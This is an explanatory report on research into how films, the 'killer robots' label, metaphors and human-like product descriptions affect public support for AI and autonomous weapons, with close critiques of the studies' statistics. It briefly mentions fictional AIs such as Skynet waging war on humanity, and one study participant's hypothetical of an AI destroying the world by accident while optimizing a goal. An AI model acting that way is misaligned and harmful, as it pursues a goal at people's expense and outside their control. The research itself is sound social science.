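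The researchers also randomly varied the pictures. One group saw an Amazon Echo Dot speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, and another saw two real household robots. A third saw a Terminator, the logo of Skynet (the AI system that builds the Terminators) and Ultron, a robot villain from the *Avengers* films. The rest saw no pictures. The four texts and four picture options made 16 combinations.

Participants then said how strongly they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money and banning AI altogether. Bingaman and colleagues reversed the scoring of the ban question and averaged the three answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

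| Text shown | Participants | Average support for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 504 | 2.59 |
| Hopeful and alarming | 473 | 2.55 |
| None | 469 | 2.50 |
| Alarming | 490 | 2.41 |

Support differed significantly only between the group that read the hopeful text and the group that read the alarming one. The paper gives the effect size as 0.17, although its averages and standard deviations give about 0.20. Neither group differed significantly from the group that read no text, so even a sentence about the end of humanity had at most a small effect on support.

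The pictures had no significant effect on their own. Chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those among the four picture groups about a quarter of the time (p = .25). The published statistics imply that no two of these groups differed by more than about 0.12 points, with a margin of error of about 0.12 points, so the film pictures are unlikely to have lowered support by more than a quarter of a point.

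Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have recognized the pictures or known what to conclude from them. Another possibility is that participants were already thinking of film robots. The definition they had all read mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves", which seems to describe HAL 9000 better than a smart speaker.

Average support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the hopeful text with the Echo Dot and Siri, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the alarming text with the film villains. That gap of 0.48 points is over half a standard deviation, but the true effect is likely smaller, because comparing the highest and lowest of 16 groups inflates the difference.

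Suppose that neither the texts nor the pictures had any effect. Each combination had about 121 participants, and individual answers had a standard deviation of about 0.91, so each group's average would still vary by luck with this standard error:

0.91 / √121 ≈ 0.083

With 16 groups, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest averages about 3.5 standard errors, or 0.29 points, apart. That is more than half the gap in the experiment. Picking the two extreme groups after seeing the results also tends to select groups whose averages were pushed apart by chance, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller gap between the same two combinations.

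The test of whether the effect of the pictures depended on the text was significant (p = .01), so the result was probably not due to luck alone. The ranking of the groups is weak evidence that the pairing mattered, even though the friendliest combination ranked highest and the most menacing ranked lowest. The texts alone would tend to put a hopeful group at the top and an alarming group at the bottom. Either set of real products would have seemed to suit the hopeful text, so the pictures would also match this pattern by luck one time in eight (2/4 × 1/4).

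The experiment suggests that a picture of a Terminator may slightly strengthen an alarming message but has little effect without one. It did not test the effect of watching a whole film, or many films over a lifetime.

### Are science fiction fans more afraid?

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used the same survey to study people's normal viewing habits. The researchers interviewed 1,205 of the participants again between September 21 and October 2, 2020, and tested whether those who watched more science fiction in March had become more or less supportive of AI by the autumn.

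Asked what first came to mind when they thought about AI, 11% of the survey's respondents mentioned science fiction and 29% mentioned robots. In Pew's 2026 survey, robots and science fiction together accounted for only 8% of answers. Pew asked for a "type" of AI, which may explain part of the difference, but the comparison suggests that many people now think of chatbots instead of robots.

In 2020, people whose first thoughts about AI included science fiction were no less supportive of AI than others. Those who thought of a danger, such as surveillance or the end of the world, scored 0.26 points lower on a support scale from 0 to 4. Frequent science fiction viewers were not significantly more likely to think of a danger.

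Viewing habits did not predict a change in support either. People who watched science fiction nearly every day ended up about 0.06 points more supportive than those who rarely watched it, after adjusting for earlier support, news habits, politics and demographics. The margin of error is roughly 0.18 points, so any overall effect over those six months was small.

Brewer and colleagues did find links within particular groups. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the predicted score was 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who didn't watch it. Among fans, the score was 1.77 for those who regularly talked about technology with friends, family or coworkers, and 2.65 for those who never did.

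The researchers suggest that the news helped fans see menacing portrayals as exaggerated. Of the 114 news stories they examined, 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger. Conversations may have had the opposite effect because killer robots are more fun to discuss than helpful ones. Both ideas are plausible, but many people who follow technology news also talk about it, and for them the two effects would work against each other. The researchers had not predicted the direction of conversation's effect. All the combined effects they tested, including one between news and conversation, explained less than one additional percent of the variation in support.

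In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,035 US adults about AI image generators between December 8 and 18, 2022, just after ChatGPT's release. People who often watched science fiction held both more positive and more negative views than people who seldom did. They scored 0.39 points higher on support for AI art, again on a scale from 0 to 4, but also 0.21 points higher on the belief that image generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles.

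Someone can enjoy AI art and still think it will put illustrators out of work. Support for AI art and these negative beliefs were almost unrelated across the sample. Science fiction viewers also chose the middle option less often in general. They may just have thought more about technology than other people, regardless of what the films had taught them.

The same survey included an experiment with real Twitter posts. A post by an artist who was "extremely concerned" about image generators lowered support for AI art by 0.28 points compared with no post, and one defending AI pictures as real art raised it by 0.23. A post presenting both sides had no significant effect. The first two effects are modest but clearer than the effect of the Terminator pictures nearly three years earlier. The posts were about the same product as the survey questions, whereas people shown a Terminator had to work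 out what it implied about funding AI research.

The artist's worried post also lowered support more among people who watched more science fiction. Films may have prepared them to take the warning seriously, or they may have paid more attention to the post because they were interested in technology.

### People who think the films are realistic

Two people can watch the same film and disagree about whether its events could happen. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues therefore asked 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020 whether entertainment media depict AI realistically. They compared the answers with the respondents' beliefs about real AI.

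The paper reports that people who considered the depictions realistic were nearly "4 times more likely" to think they could have an affectionate relationship with an AI. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of agreeing (the number who agreed divided by the number who didn't) instead of the percentages. Odds ratios sound more dramatic when many people agree. The paper's counts give these percentages:

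| Belief about AI | Think depictions are realistic | Think they are unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| Could have affection for an AI | 42% | 15% |
| Optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |

The percentages for affection and optimism leave out people who answered neutrally. People who found the depictions realistic were more optimistic about AI, which would be surprising if believing in films mainly made people afraid. They were also less likely to think that AI could replace jobs or watch people, although AI could already do both to some extent.

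People who found AI in films realistic were only slightly more likely to think that AI could take over the world. Nader and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = .005), but a standard test on the printed counts gives a p-value of about .19, so it could easily be due to chance. Their test may have included people who were neutral about realism. Another result is also evidence against films being the source of this belief, since people who said they got information about AI from entertainment were about as likely as everyone else to hold it.

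The films people had in mind may explain the optimism, since a person who calls films about AI "realistic" may be thinking of a charming voice assistant. In the same survey, 54% of participants called the portrayal of AI in *Her*, a romance between a man and an operating system, realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films. When asked which images of AI came to mind, more people chose helpful robots (647) than killer robots (527).

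Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who already imagine befriending an AI are likely to find *Her* more believable.

Nader and colleagues also showed clips from *Terminator 2* to small groups of students and staff at the University of Texas. Only one participant considered such a disaster realistic, but expected it to look nothing like the film. This participant imagined an AI system that is brilliant in one way and "extremely stupid in another way", and that destroys the world by accident while trying to optimize some product. That scenario is much closer to what researchers mean by misalignment than Skynet's war on humanity is.

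### Familiar stories seem more likely

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) asked a representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about eight common stories of what AI might do. The paper does not date the survey. Participants said whether they had heard each story in the media or in conversation. They also rated, on ten-point scales, how concerned or excited it made them and how likely they thought it was to come true. The table counts only people who chose one of the three points at the relevant end of a scale.

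| AI might... | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make people over-reliant on machines and replace humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Make people prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
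| Let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

Across the eight stories, recognition and concern were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.03). For example, only 20% of people had heard the story that people might come to prefer AI to human company, yet it concerned as many people as the best-known story, which was about over-reliance on machines.

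However, recognition and perceived likelihood are strongly correlated (r = 0.82). This fits the availability heuristic, because familiar events are easier to recall. If films make a robot uprising familiar, they could make it seem more likely without making people dislike the idea any more.

But there are only eight stories, and people may have heard the likelier ones more often because journalists write about things that are already happening. For example, computers had been making daily life easier for decades, while nothing had come close to making people immortal. The question also covered news and conversation as well as fiction, so we can't tell how much of the familiarity came from films.

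When Cave and colleagues asked participants to explain AI in their own words, only 14 of the 622 explanations mentioned fiction, while 25% mentioned robots. Some people may have taken their idea of a robot from a film without naming it. About 8% of the explanations expressed anxiety, some with a single word such as "scary" or "creepy".

### Who chooses science fiction?

If science fiction attracts people who like technology, each film could make its fans more afraid of AI and still leave them more positive about it than the average person. A survey comparing fans with other people would then make the films look harmless or even reassuring.

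Such comparisons can be misleading, as gender differences show. In the British survey, 48% of men and 39% of women had heard that computers might become more powerful than us. Cave and colleagues suggest that this is because science fiction has mostly targeted adolescent boys. In the 2020 American survey, women supported AI less than men did, and the gap grew over the following six months. Men therefore probably know more stories about robot uprisings, yet they are less opposed to AI. This doesn't mean the stories reassured them, since men and women differ in many other ways that could affect their views.

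The 2020 survey dealt with part of this problem by taking people's earlier support for AI into account. But a 50-year-old may have formed an opinion of AI after seeing *The Terminator* as a teenager, and six more months of viewing could leave that opinion unchanged. The lack of an overall link is therefore good evidence against a quick effect of viewing, but weak evidence against cultivation, which works over years.

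Researchers could randomly assign people to watch a full-length film about AI or an unrelated one, then question them immediately and again months later. Random assignment would remove self-selection, but even the comparison group would have grown up with killer robots in popular culture.

### Films and presidents

A film could affect policy by influencing a few powerful viewers, even if it leaves most of its audience unmoved. A 2018 report by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence concluded that misleading stories about AI can influence policymakers, according to *AI-powered narrative building for facilitating public participation and engagement*. The report based this conclusion on consulting people and did not measure the effect. The better-known evidence is anecdotes about presidents.

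Reagan watched *The Day After* at Camp David about a month before the public did, and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". In *The Day After* (2023), Craig argues that the film was one of several events in late 1983 that led to a "stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Overpeck, however, finds no immediate effect on foreign policy. Reagan kept insisting on placing new missiles in Europe, and arms talks did not resume for more than a year.

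The diary is good evidence that the film upset Reagan, but not that it changed what he did. Craig's own account includes other causes, and in early November, a few weeks after Reagan saw the film, the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for an attack. According to Overpeck, Reagan also responded to the film by speeding up research on missile defense, which was not what campaigners for a nuclear freeze had hoped for.

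Earlier in 1983, Reagan had seen *WarGames*, in which a teenager hacks into a military computer that then nearly starts a nuclear war. The journalist Fred Kaplan writes in *Dark Territory* (2016) that Reagan asked the country's top general whether this could really happen. The general looked into it and replied that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

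Here the film seems to have prompted a specific question, which makes the story more convincing than most. But the general's findings presumably did more than the film to justify the directive. And the directive was about protecting computers from intruders, not about the danger of a machine that might start a war by itself.

President Joe Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain before signing an executive order on AI in October 2023. Bruce Reed, an aide who watched it with him, told the Associated Press that the film had given Biden more to worry about. Reed also implied that Biden may already have been worried, and ChatGPT had been public for 11 months when Biden signed the order.

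## Did the name "killer robots" create opposition to autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human input. Israel's Harpy drone, for example, detects enemy radars and dives into them. In 2012 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch argued for a ban on such weapons in *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, and in April 2013 an international coalition launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Governments have discussed possible limits on these weapons at the United Nations since 2013.

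Critics said the campaign's name frightened people into supporting a ban. Duck of Minerva, an international affairs blog, quotes an early 2013 Forbes article in which Gregory McNeal accused Human Rights Watch of "scare tactics". Another critic blamed films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* for teaching Americans that machines acting without human input would be humanity's downfall. Duck of Minerva's *Beyond Robopocalypticism* (2013) replies that American science fiction also contains many killer robots that nobody seems to mind.

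The accusation matters because of the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war. Where no treaty covers a weapon, the clause refers to principles that include "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners cite polls as evidence that autonomous weapons offend that conscience, but the polls would be poor evidence if respondents were reacting to a scary name.

### The 2013 survey

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested the accusation a few weeks after the campaign's launch. The pollster YouGov surveyed 1,000 US adults for Carpenter between May 10 and 12, 2013, when few people had knowingly used AI. The university's *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013) reports that 55% opposed developing autonomous weapons, including 39% strongly opposed. Nearly 20% were unsure, which leaves about a quarter in favor.

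Active-duty military personnel were the most opposed group, at 73%. Carpenter found this notable because some opponents of the campaign had said that only the military should make such decisions. But well under 1% of American adults are on active duty, so the sample probably included very few of them.

Carpenter varied the wording of two questions. The question about the weapons used either dry military language or the phrase "lethal robots", and the question about the campaign mentioned either the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons". About 500 people saw each version. The wording made almost no difference to either answer, and a majority supported a ban campaign under both descriptions.

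Carpenter could have missed a small effect, because with groups of 500 the margin of error is about 0.12 standard deviations, or six percentage points. But even a six-point effect could not have created the majority against the weapons. If 58% had opposed them under the more alarming wording and 52% under the other, opponents would still have clearly outnumbered supporters in both groups.

A weakness of the test is that people saw the exact phrase "killer robots" only in the question about the campaign, after they had judged the weapons. They had also read that machines would make the targeting decisions, so they knew more than someone who sees only a headline about killer robots. In several other experiments, names mattered most to people who knew little else.

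The name may also have helped the campaign by attracting journalists. Carpenter thought it affected media coverage, and conversations with campaigners suggested that this had been its main purpose. A survey can't measure this effect, because everyone who takes part has to pay attention to the subject.

### Do science fiction fans react differently?

Kevin Young and Carpenter published a fuller analysis in 2018, *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?*, and summarized it for the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which films and television shows they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots. Half were asked this before the questions about autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first group had the films fresh in mind when they gave their opinions. Young and Carpenter also varied whether the questions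 used the label "killer robots".

Neither the label nor the film questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Each comparison had about 500 people per group, so a large effect is very unlikely but a small one is possible. The film result is similar to the later finding that pictures of a Terminator did not significantly change support for AI on their own.

Young and Carpenter call the original result on labels "an earlier exploratory analysis". The sample size and design also match, so both publications may rest on the same 1,000 interviews. If they do, they count as one piece of evidence against a label effect instead of two.

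Young and Carpenter found that the most devoted viewers of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other people, and more so if they answered questions about films before questions about the weapons. They found this pattern only in that group and call it a strong effect in a small subculture.

The greater opposition among fans is only a correlation, and people who worry about machines may choose such films. The effect of the film questions is better evidence in principle because the researchers varied their order at random. But there can't have been many devoted fans to compare. Suppose they made up a tenth of the sample, so that 50 answered the film questions first and 50 answered them afterwards. The margin of error for the difference between those two groups would be:

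1.96 × √(1/50 + 1/50) ≈ 0.39

A difference would therefore have to reach about 0.39 standard deviations to be significant, and a difference that large would probably be an overestimate. Comparing people at several levels of viewing also gives researchers more chances to find a significant difference. The study is worth repeating with more fans, but its result is too weak to support a claim about how films affect opinion. Even if the effect is real, a shift of 0.39 standard deviations in a tenth of the population would move the national average by only 0.04.

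Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. Young and Carpenter take this as a sign that people fear the weapons themselves. This supports their conclusion modestly at best, because people often don't know what has shaped their opinions.

### Asking people whether fiction influenced them

Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, asked whether portrayals of weaponized AI in popular culture had influenced people's thinking on regulation. YouGov surveyed about 510 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. In India 57% said yes, as did 51% in the United States and 39% in France, while 51% in Japan were unsure.

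Half of Americans said that fiction had influenced them, which seems to contradict Young and Carpenter. But the survey had just asked several questions about fictional stories of AI in war, which would have brought such stories to mind. The question also requires people to guess what they would have thought if they had never seen those films. When asked to explain their answers, 42% of Americans and 76% of Japanese respondents said they didn't know.

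Bode and colleagues found that the most influential type of story in all four countries was about AI making weapons smarter and more capable, ahead of stories about machines overthrowing people. Many written answers mentioned more ordinary dangers, such as unreliable technology or people with bad intentions. Bode and colleagues suggest that the Terminator may have less influence than many people assume, and they do not claim that fiction caused anyone's views on regulation.

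Opposition also varied between countries, which a single English-language slogan would not explain. Bode and colleagues cite a 2020 Ipsos poll in which 55% of Americans and 59% of Japanese opposed autonomous weapons, while 56% of Indians supported them. Several Indian respondents in the later survey said such weapons would help the army protect people.

### Does opposition depend on the scenario?

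Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, challenged Carpenter's conclusions in 2016. He agreed that Americans tended to oppose autonomous weapons when surveyed without context, but suspected that many would change their minds if the weapons seemed useful. In an online experiment, some participants read scenarios in which autonomous weapons would protect US troops or work better than the alternatives.

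Among respondents given no scenario, 48% opposed autonomous weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Support rose when the scenario made the weapons seem more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition was "contextual" and that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

In a reply on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that leading questions can get people to say almost anything, so researchers who want to know the public's view should ask without priming. Horowitz had also left out unfavorable scenarios, such as weapons malfunctioning or killing civilians, although people in the 2013 survey had raised both fears. Carpenter's deeper objection was that a conscience is supposed to restrain people when breaking a moral rule would be useful. Some people will accept torture if told it would stop a ticking bomb, but that doesn't show they have no moral objection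 to it.

Carpenter added that 50% remained strongly opposed even in the favorable scenarios. That figure is hard to reconcile with Horowitz's baseline, in which only 48% expressed any opposition, so it is not good evidence for either side.

Horowitz, in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, answered that the experiment was meant to test whether arguments politicians might really use would change opinion, not to measure the public conscience. Carpenter had already found opposition without any context, so the informative test was whether favorable arguments could weaken it. Horowitz also pointed out that a question without a scenario isn't neutral. Someone who opposes "autonomous weapons" may be a pacifist who opposes all weapons.

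*How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* (2015) had already warned that emotional priming, human-like descriptions of robots, and questions about particular uses of such weapons could bias surveys. Horowitz's experiment is convincing evidence that arguments for the weapons reduce opposition. But Carpenter is right that it can't show what people would end up thinking if they heard both sides.

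In a more recent US poll, support also depended on whether another country was developing AI weapons. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between April 25 and May 5, 2025, and Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that 53% supported building the weapons if another country was doing so. Strong support was 25% under that condition and 12% without it.

### What if the machine makes fewer mistakes?

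In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested some of the moral and practical concerns missing from Horowitz's experiment. They recruited 999 US adults through Prolific between June 7 and 9, 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Participants read about a UN-backed operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. A commander about to attack a suspected training camp in a village could use either a human-piloted drone or an autonomous one. Either drone could kill civilians mistaken for insurgents.

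Participants chose which drone the commander should use. Some read nothing more about the risk to civilians, while others read that past operations showed an equal risk for both drones or a lower risk for the autonomous one. The published results include the 7% figure in the table below and odds ratios for the differences between groups. A share of 7% means odds of 7/93, or 0.075. Telling people the risks were equal roughly doubled the odds to 0.15, or about 13%. The last two estimates apply the other two ratios in the same way.

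| Information about the risk to civilians | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat lower for the autonomous drone | about 61% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | about 66% |

The increase from 13% to 61% is very large for a survey experiment. The difference between the last two groups was not significant, so about a third of people seem to have preferred a human pilot even if far more civilians would die.

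People who received no information about risk apparently made pessimistic assumptions about it. In a separate survey, 300 Americans put the risk of hitting the wrong people at an average of 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Many explained their choice by saying that a person would be better at telling civilians from fighters. But fear of mistakes can't fully explain the preference, because people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the human pilot.

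The experiment also tested the argument that nobody would be responsible for a machine's mistakes. One group read that the risks were equal and that military officers would be held responsible for any unlawful killing of civilians. This group was no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who read only that the risks were equal. In another survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief didn't predict which drone they preferred.

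Some campaigners argue that a machine violates human dignity by killing people whose lives it cannot value. Rosendorf and colleagues asked 836 of their original participants about dignity a month later. Participants who cared more about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many set the concern aside when that drone was less likely to hit civilians. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two kinds of drone, although 41% thought killing by a computer program was less ethical. People may therefore have a moral objection to autonomous weapons that they wouldn't describe as a matter of dignity.

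A person could choose the autonomous drone without supporting autonomous weapons. The commander was going to attack either way, so someone who wanted to ban both drones might still have picked the one that would kill fewer civilians. The enemy was also a terrorist group, which could have made people more willing to accept any effective weapon.

In an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann later tested whether the type of enemy mattered. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports no significant difference between facing a terrorist group and facing an aggressive state. People responded similarly to information about risk in all four countries, though overall support was highest in China.

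### Names, uses and error rates

People also distinguish between military uses of AI when nobody calls them killer robots. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, conducted in January 2026. Respondents rated six uses that varied in whether they involved lethal force and how much a human controlled them. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as human control decreased. In every country, including China and the United States, support was lowest for fully autonomous lethal force.

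Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw AI as beneficial were more supportive of its military uses, which was the strongest relationship in their study. People who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive. They suggest that some of these people may consider military AI dangerous but necessary. A slogan that made people more afraid of AI might therefore not make them want to ban AI weapons.

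Facts about use changed opinion much more than the name did. The difference between Carpenter's two wordings probably changed opposition by no more than about six points, while a lower stated risk to civilians raised the share of people choosing an autonomous drone by nearly 50 points. These figures are not directly comparable, because one measures general approval and the other a choice between two weapons, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the American surveys about civilian drones, the purpose of the aircraft also mattered far more than its name.

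People who change their minds because of accurate error rates have not been misled, since it is reasonable to prefer a weapon that kills fewer civilians. But participants had to accept the researchers' figures as true. Outside an experiment, the public usually depends on armies and manufacturers for such figures and has little ability to check them. A false claim that a weapon rarely makes mistakes could mislead people far more than the name "killer robots" seems to have done.

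## Do metaphors and human-like descriptions change trust and policy choices?

A metaphor can suggest what to do about a problem as well as how to feel about it. People who hear that countries are in an AI race may conclude that their own country should speed up, while people who hear AI compared to a nuclear weapon may think of treaties and inspectors. The best-known evidence that metaphors influence policy choices comes from experiments about crime, and researchers disagree about how strong that evidence is.

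### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students at two California universities a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city, and half that it was a virus "infecting" the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote down what Addison should do.

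In a preliminary survey, 28 people said how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. They wanted to catch the beast and then kill or cage it, but to trace the source of the virus and stop it spreading. The students' ideas about crime followed the same pattern. Among those who read about crime as a beast, 74% favored enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, over social reform, such as better schools, compared with 56% of those who read about it as a virus. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, most students picked the statistics and only 3% picked the metaphor.

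Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four online experiments with other Americans. In two of them, participants chose which part of the problem to investigate, instead of proposing a solution.

| Where the word appeared | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence of the report (proposing a solution) | 71% | 54% |
| In a separate task before the report (proposing a solution) | 64% | 65% |
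| First sentence of the report (choosing what to investigate) | 40% | 22% |
| Last sentence of the report (choosing what to investigate) | 31% | 36% |

The second row is evidence against simple priming. People who had just thought of a synonym for "beast" had the idea in mind, but it made no difference unless the report applied the word to crime. The last row suggests that a metaphor works by shaping how people read what follows, but with about 85 people per group, that result has a margin of error of around 14 percentage points.

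None of these experiments included a report that described crime only in plain terms. The second row comes closest, and its 64% to 65% falls between the 54% and 71% in the first row. Thibodeau and Boroditsky take this as a sign that both metaphors had an effect, which is plausible but relies on comparing two separate groups of volunteers.

### The argument over neighborhood watch

In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of measures. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tried to reproduce this in four experiments and found no effect. They tested 253 people in the Netherlands in April 2013, then 259, 252 and 1,026 people in the United States between November 2013 and August 2014.

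They also improved the design by adding a third group, which read that "crime is a problem". In some versions of the report, they removed other phrases that could support either metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened". Participants ranked five measures, and their score was the number of enforcement measures in their top two. In the largest experiment, the average score was 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". The difference between the two metaphors was about 0.04 points, with a margin of error of about 0.11.

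In the first two experiments, people also ranked the measures before reading. The Americans' average rose from 0.75 to 1.15 after they read about Addison, whichever version they saw. The facts about rising crime may have changed their minds far more than the metaphors did. But the first ranking was about major cities in general and the second was about Addison, so people may have thought that Addison needed tougher measures.

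Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the result depended on one of the five measures, which combined neighborhood watch programs with community outreach. Everyone had been counting it as enforcement. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), Americans had rated it 59 in 2011, but a new group rated it 37 in 2014. The reply combined data from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one, for a total of 876 people. Counting people's first choices both ways gives opposite results:

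| Neighborhood watch counted as | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 54% | 61% |
| Reform | 34% | 30% |

The metaphors seemed to affect support for this one measure, which was the first choice of 32% of people who read about a virus and 20% of those who read about a beast. The 2014 ratings are also a good reason to count it as reform. But a researcher who can choose between two ways of counting after the fact has more chances to find the expected result. The four-point gap in the second row also has a margin of error of about six points.

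Thibodeau and Boroditsky still report a significant effect (p = .041). Their statistical model let the effect differ between men and women, so this p-value applies only to women. The estimated effect for men is almost exactly zero.

They also ran a cleaner test with 521 Americans and only two options, more police patrols or better education. Of the people who read about a beast, 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% of those who read about a virus. The paper reports a p-value of .039, but that is for a test of whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. Comparing the two percentages directly gives about .08, so the gap could fairly easily be due to chance. In the same experiment, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols. The 2011 paper had described the metaphors' effect as larger than the difference between the parties, but here it was about a third as large.

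Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the original experiment with 115 people in Germany, nearly all of them students. They call the replication successful, but the evidence is weak. They got a significant result (p = .034) after leaving out 30 people whose answers combined enforcement and reform equally, and using a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The effect was not significant when they scored the answers exactly as in the original study.

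Reviews that pool many experiments find that metaphors are slightly more persuasive than literal language on average, with large differences between studies. One such review, *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* by Brugman, Burgers and Vis, includes Steen and colleagues' experiments but not the 2011 ones, which had no literal version for comparison. A single metaphor can probably move policy choices by a few percentage points in some cases. The 18-point difference in the first crime experiment is a poor guide to what metaphors for AI might do.

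### A toddler or a shrewd executive

Metaphors for AI products often describe a kind of person, such as an assistant or an expert. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how such metaphors affect people who then use the product. The study appeared two years before ChatGPT, when chatbots were already common, especially for bookings and customer service, but few people had used one that could discuss almost anything.

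The researchers first had people rate metaphors for warmth and competence. A toddler seems warm but not very competent, while a shrewd executive seems competent but cold. In the main experiment, 260 participants each read one metaphor and then planned a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris by messaging what they thought was an AI system. The replies actually came from a person who didn't know which metaphor the participant had seen, which kept the quality of the conversation roughly the same for everyone.

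After the conversation, people who had read a metaphor promising low competence rated the system as more usable and were more willing to adopt it and cooperate with it than people who had read one promising high competence. In a second experiment with more metaphors, willingness to adopt the system fell quickly as the promised competence rose. By contrast, people who expected a warm system liked it more and talked to it for longer.

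People who had not yet used the system preferred metaphors that implied high competence and warmth. Describing a product as an expert may therefore attract customers who then feel let down. Khadpe and colleagues explain this disappointment with contrast theory, in which people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. The findings on warmth fit the rival assimilation theory, in which people see what they expect to see.

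It isn't obvious why judgments of competence would show contrast while judgments of warmth show assimilation. Perhaps people could check whether the system found a suitable trip, but relied more on their expectations when judging friendliness from a few typed messages.

Khadpe and colleagues also compare two real Microsoft chatbots that used the same underlying technology. Microsoft described Tay as an "AI that's got no chill" and Xiaoice as an "empathetic ear", and users abused Tay but embraced Xiaoice. This is only an illustration, because the chatbots served different countries and differed in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that metaphors cannot explain the whole difference in users' reactions.

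The experiment's findings probably apply less to chatbots in 2026. Many people have now used ChatGPT or its rivals, and a short description is unlikely to change their expectations as much as it did in 2020, when few had talked to such a capable system. Descriptions may still matter for new products, such as agents that make purchases on a user's behalf. The study also measured whether people liked a system, not whether they thought it was dangerous. People might enjoy planning a trip with an AI system that seems like a toddler but still be alarmed if it ran a power station.

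### Products that "know" and "decide"

Critics of the AI industry often argue that words like "know", "decide" and "neural" make people trust software too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested this with 954 people recruited through Prolific. They invented 16 products in eight pairs, like two tutoring apps or two self-driving vehicles, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each.

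The human-like descriptions presented the product as a thinker that believes or decides, an agent that acts on its own, something biological with neurons, or a speaker that tells users things. Every participant saw all eight pairs, each with one product described in human-like language and the other in plain language. Some participants chose which product they would trust more for themselves, some chose which would give most users better results, and some answered both questions.

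Human-like language had almost no overall effect on which product people chose. When choosing for themselves, people picked the product with the human-like description 2,544 times (51%) and the one with the plain description 2,441 times (49%). The margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so any general preference for human-like language must be very small. The result was nearly identical when people chose for most users.

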